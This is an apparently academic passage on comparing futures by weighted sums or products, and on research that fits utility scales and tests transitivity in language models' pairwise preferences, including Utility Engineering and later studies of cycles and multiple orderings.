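A weighted sum avoids all of these problems if the scales are fixed. It ranks every pair, never produces a cycle and cannot lead a careful person into a money pump. It also makes disagreements easy to find. Someone who thinks quality of life matters twice as much as the other dimensions gets totals of 17, 21 and 17, and prefers F2. Someone who triples the weight of self-government gets 21, 16 and 23, and prefers F3. They can see that they disagree about the weights and argue about those.

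The product is more sensitive than the sum to errors in low scores. If F2's score for self-government should be 2 instead of 1, its product doubles from 42 to 84 and F2 overtakes F3. Its sum rises by one point, as it would for a one-point error in any score. That is enough for a tie with F1 here, but only because the totals were close. Scores for the distant future are largely guesses, so the sum's stability is a serious advantage.

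Products also require a meaningful zero. If we add 5 to every score for self-government, which changes only where the scale begins, the products become 160, 252 and 160, and F2 replaces F3 as the best. The order of the sums stays the same. Sums, however, depend on the size of the units. Halving the unit for quality of life doubles every score on that dimension, which changes the sums but not the order of the products.

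Someone who believes that value is a product can still use a weighted sum for small changes. Near F3, one extra point of scale or quality adds 20 to the product, and one extra point of self-government adds 16. Moving from (4, 4, 5) to (4.1, 4.1, 4.9) should therefore add 2 + 2 − 1.6 = 2.4, and the product does rise from 80 to about 82.4. But the same weights give F1 a total of 288, F2 276 and F3 240, so F3 comes last even though it has the highest product. A weighted sum that works well for two policies with similar results can fail badly for futures as different as these three. The series of pains has the same pattern, if the usual judgements about it are right.

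### Fitting one scale to the choices of an AI model

One can collect judgements about pairs of outcomes and look for a scale that would explain them, instead of choosing weights. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick the same letter when they have no clear preference, and usually asked each question ten times.

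They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

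This method assumes the Internal Aspects View. It gives each outcome one average and one variance, whatever the outcome is compared with, and the outcome with the higher average is always the more likely choice. The fitted scale therefore cannot contain a cycle, and the method has to treat any cycle in the answers as noise.

Mazeika and colleagues checked the answers for cycles before fitting scales to them. They drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that the choices among them formed a cycle. This probability fell as models became more capable, to below 1 per cent for the largest. Choosing at random within each pair would give 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles. The fitted scales also predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

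A model could still make every judgement that Temkin describes and have a low rate of cycles across random sets of three. Suppose that 100 of the 500 outcomes were the pains E1 to E100, and that the model compared them by the earlier rule, which ignores duration when two intensities differ by more than 50. Among the pains alone, 41,650 of the 161,700 sets of three would be cycles, or about 26 per cent. But 500 outcomes contain 20.7 million sets of three. If the model produced no other cycles, the overall rate would be only 0.2 per cent, well below the figure that Mazeika and colleagues report. A test for cycles of Temkin's kind therefore has to use a series designed to produce them.

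Their work on exchange rates builds in another assumption. To find how many units of one good a model would trade for another, they fitted utility to the quantity N with the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

From such curves they inferred, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A logarithm grows without limit, so whenever a is positive, enough of one good outweighs any given amount of another. On the Second Standard View, this is sometimes false, and a curve of this form cannot represent the exceptions. The researchers also left out goods that the curve fitted badly, where one might expect a limit to appear.

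### Successors and critics

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The answers passed checks for transitivity, and the fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average, though about one in eighteen went against the scale. The paper's subtitle, *A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models*, suggests that a model will not necessarily act on its ranking.

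Models are less consistent in some practical tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests language models as judges of long answers and counts how often their verdicts on three answers form a cycle. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should carry over to new ones. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote stronger and weaker versions to make seven-step "ladders". They kept 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 fixed statements. A model should choose an improved outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the original, so the share of choices in an outcome's favour should never fall as we go up its ladder.

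| Model | Share of ladder comparisons that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A model fails if it chooses one step 50 per cent of the time and the next 48 per cent, which is hardly a reversal of preference. They also excluded 92 outcomes that could be improved only in quantity, which made the ladders cleaner but removed the trade-offs between quantity and quality that spectrum arguments depend on.

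A consistent order would still not guarantee consistent amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one dollar value per item can account for all of a model's answers, including answers about items offered with prices. A model might always rank a car above a bicycle and a bicycle above a book, yet give incompatible answers about how much money would make up the difference. Adding up a model's values requires the amounts as well as the order.

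### One ordering or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single scale with noise can explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven language models with public parameters to compare every pair in four lists of fifty items, judging which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

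If choices come from one scale and every item has the same kind of noise, a model that picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the answers fell short of this condition by more than such a scale could produce. The result remained when they held the wording and option order fixed.

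A model can violate the condition without having cyclic preferences. If it picked A over C only 70 per cent of the time, it would violate the condition but still rank A above B above C. The scale that Mazeika and colleagues fit can also violate it, because it allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose B and C have utilities of exactly 1 and 0, and A has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 5. The model then always picks B over C but picks A over C only 66 per cent of the time. So the test rules out a single scale with equal noise for all outcomes, but not all single scales. Some of the answers did form cycles, however, which no Thurstonian scale allows. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

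Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from a mixture of several transitive orderings, a possibility Regenwetter and his colleagues raised about human preferences. For example, if a model ranked the three futures by the sum in a third of its answers, by the capped sum in another third, and by the product in the rest, it would choose F1 over F2, F2 over F3, and F3 over F1, each two-thirds of the time.

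Mixtures of up to five orderings usually predicted held-back answers at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest on half-lives and the self-driving car. Chawla and colleagues caution that correlated noise could produce the same pattern, and they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. They claim only that the models behave as if such orderings produced their answers, and they do not conclude that any underlying preference is cyclic.

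City populations are numbers, so "larger than" is transitive, but four of the seven models seemed to use more than one ordering of cities when answering factual questions about them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the main one. These inconsistencies are mistakes, so when the same models give cyclic answers about whom to sacrifice, their answers are weak evidence that betterness itself is cyclic.

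Some researchers want to represent cycles instead of explaining them away. Developers often train language models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single reward and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the difference between two rewards. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) says that this cannot capture intransitive preferences effectively, and describes an alternative that gives each answer a list of numbers. In a simple version with two numbers each, the score for (a₁, a₂) against (b₁, b₂) is

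a₁b₂ − a₂b₁,

and the first answer wins if the score is positive. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, −1). A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 1. As in Muñoz's examples, every item keeps the same list in every comparison. Such a system could learn people's cyclic judgements and pass them on, which is useful if the judgements are right and harmful if they are mistakes.

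### Whether anyone varied the options

A mixture of orderings and a fixed list can each explain cycles even if an outcome's value does not depend on the alternatives. To test for that dependence, researchers would have to change the other available options and see whether the ranking of the same two outcomes changes. Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues, and Chawla and colleagues all fitted or tested their scales on choices between two options.

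*Utility Engineering* tested robustness by varying the language, spelling, phrasing and labels of its questions, and by placing some of them after long passages of computer code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), subtitled *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values*, disputes this stability. But the context of a question is different from the set of alternatives it offers. A model could answer differently in different settings even if, within each setting, the value it assigns to an outcome doesn't depend on the alternatives.

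Mazeika and colleagues came closer in one experiment, in which they asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum to save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was just over 60 per cent of the time. The remaining answers might show that choosing among many paintings differs from making a series of choices between two, but they might equally reflect noise or paintings that came to mind more easily. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

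A direct test would ask models to rank A and A+ from the Mere Addition Paradox, first on their own and then with B also available, and count how often the ranking reversed. A test of the spectrum argument would need to compare every pair in a series of pains. A series of a hundred pains has 4,950 pairs, about four times the 1,225 that Chawla and colleagues put to each model for each list.
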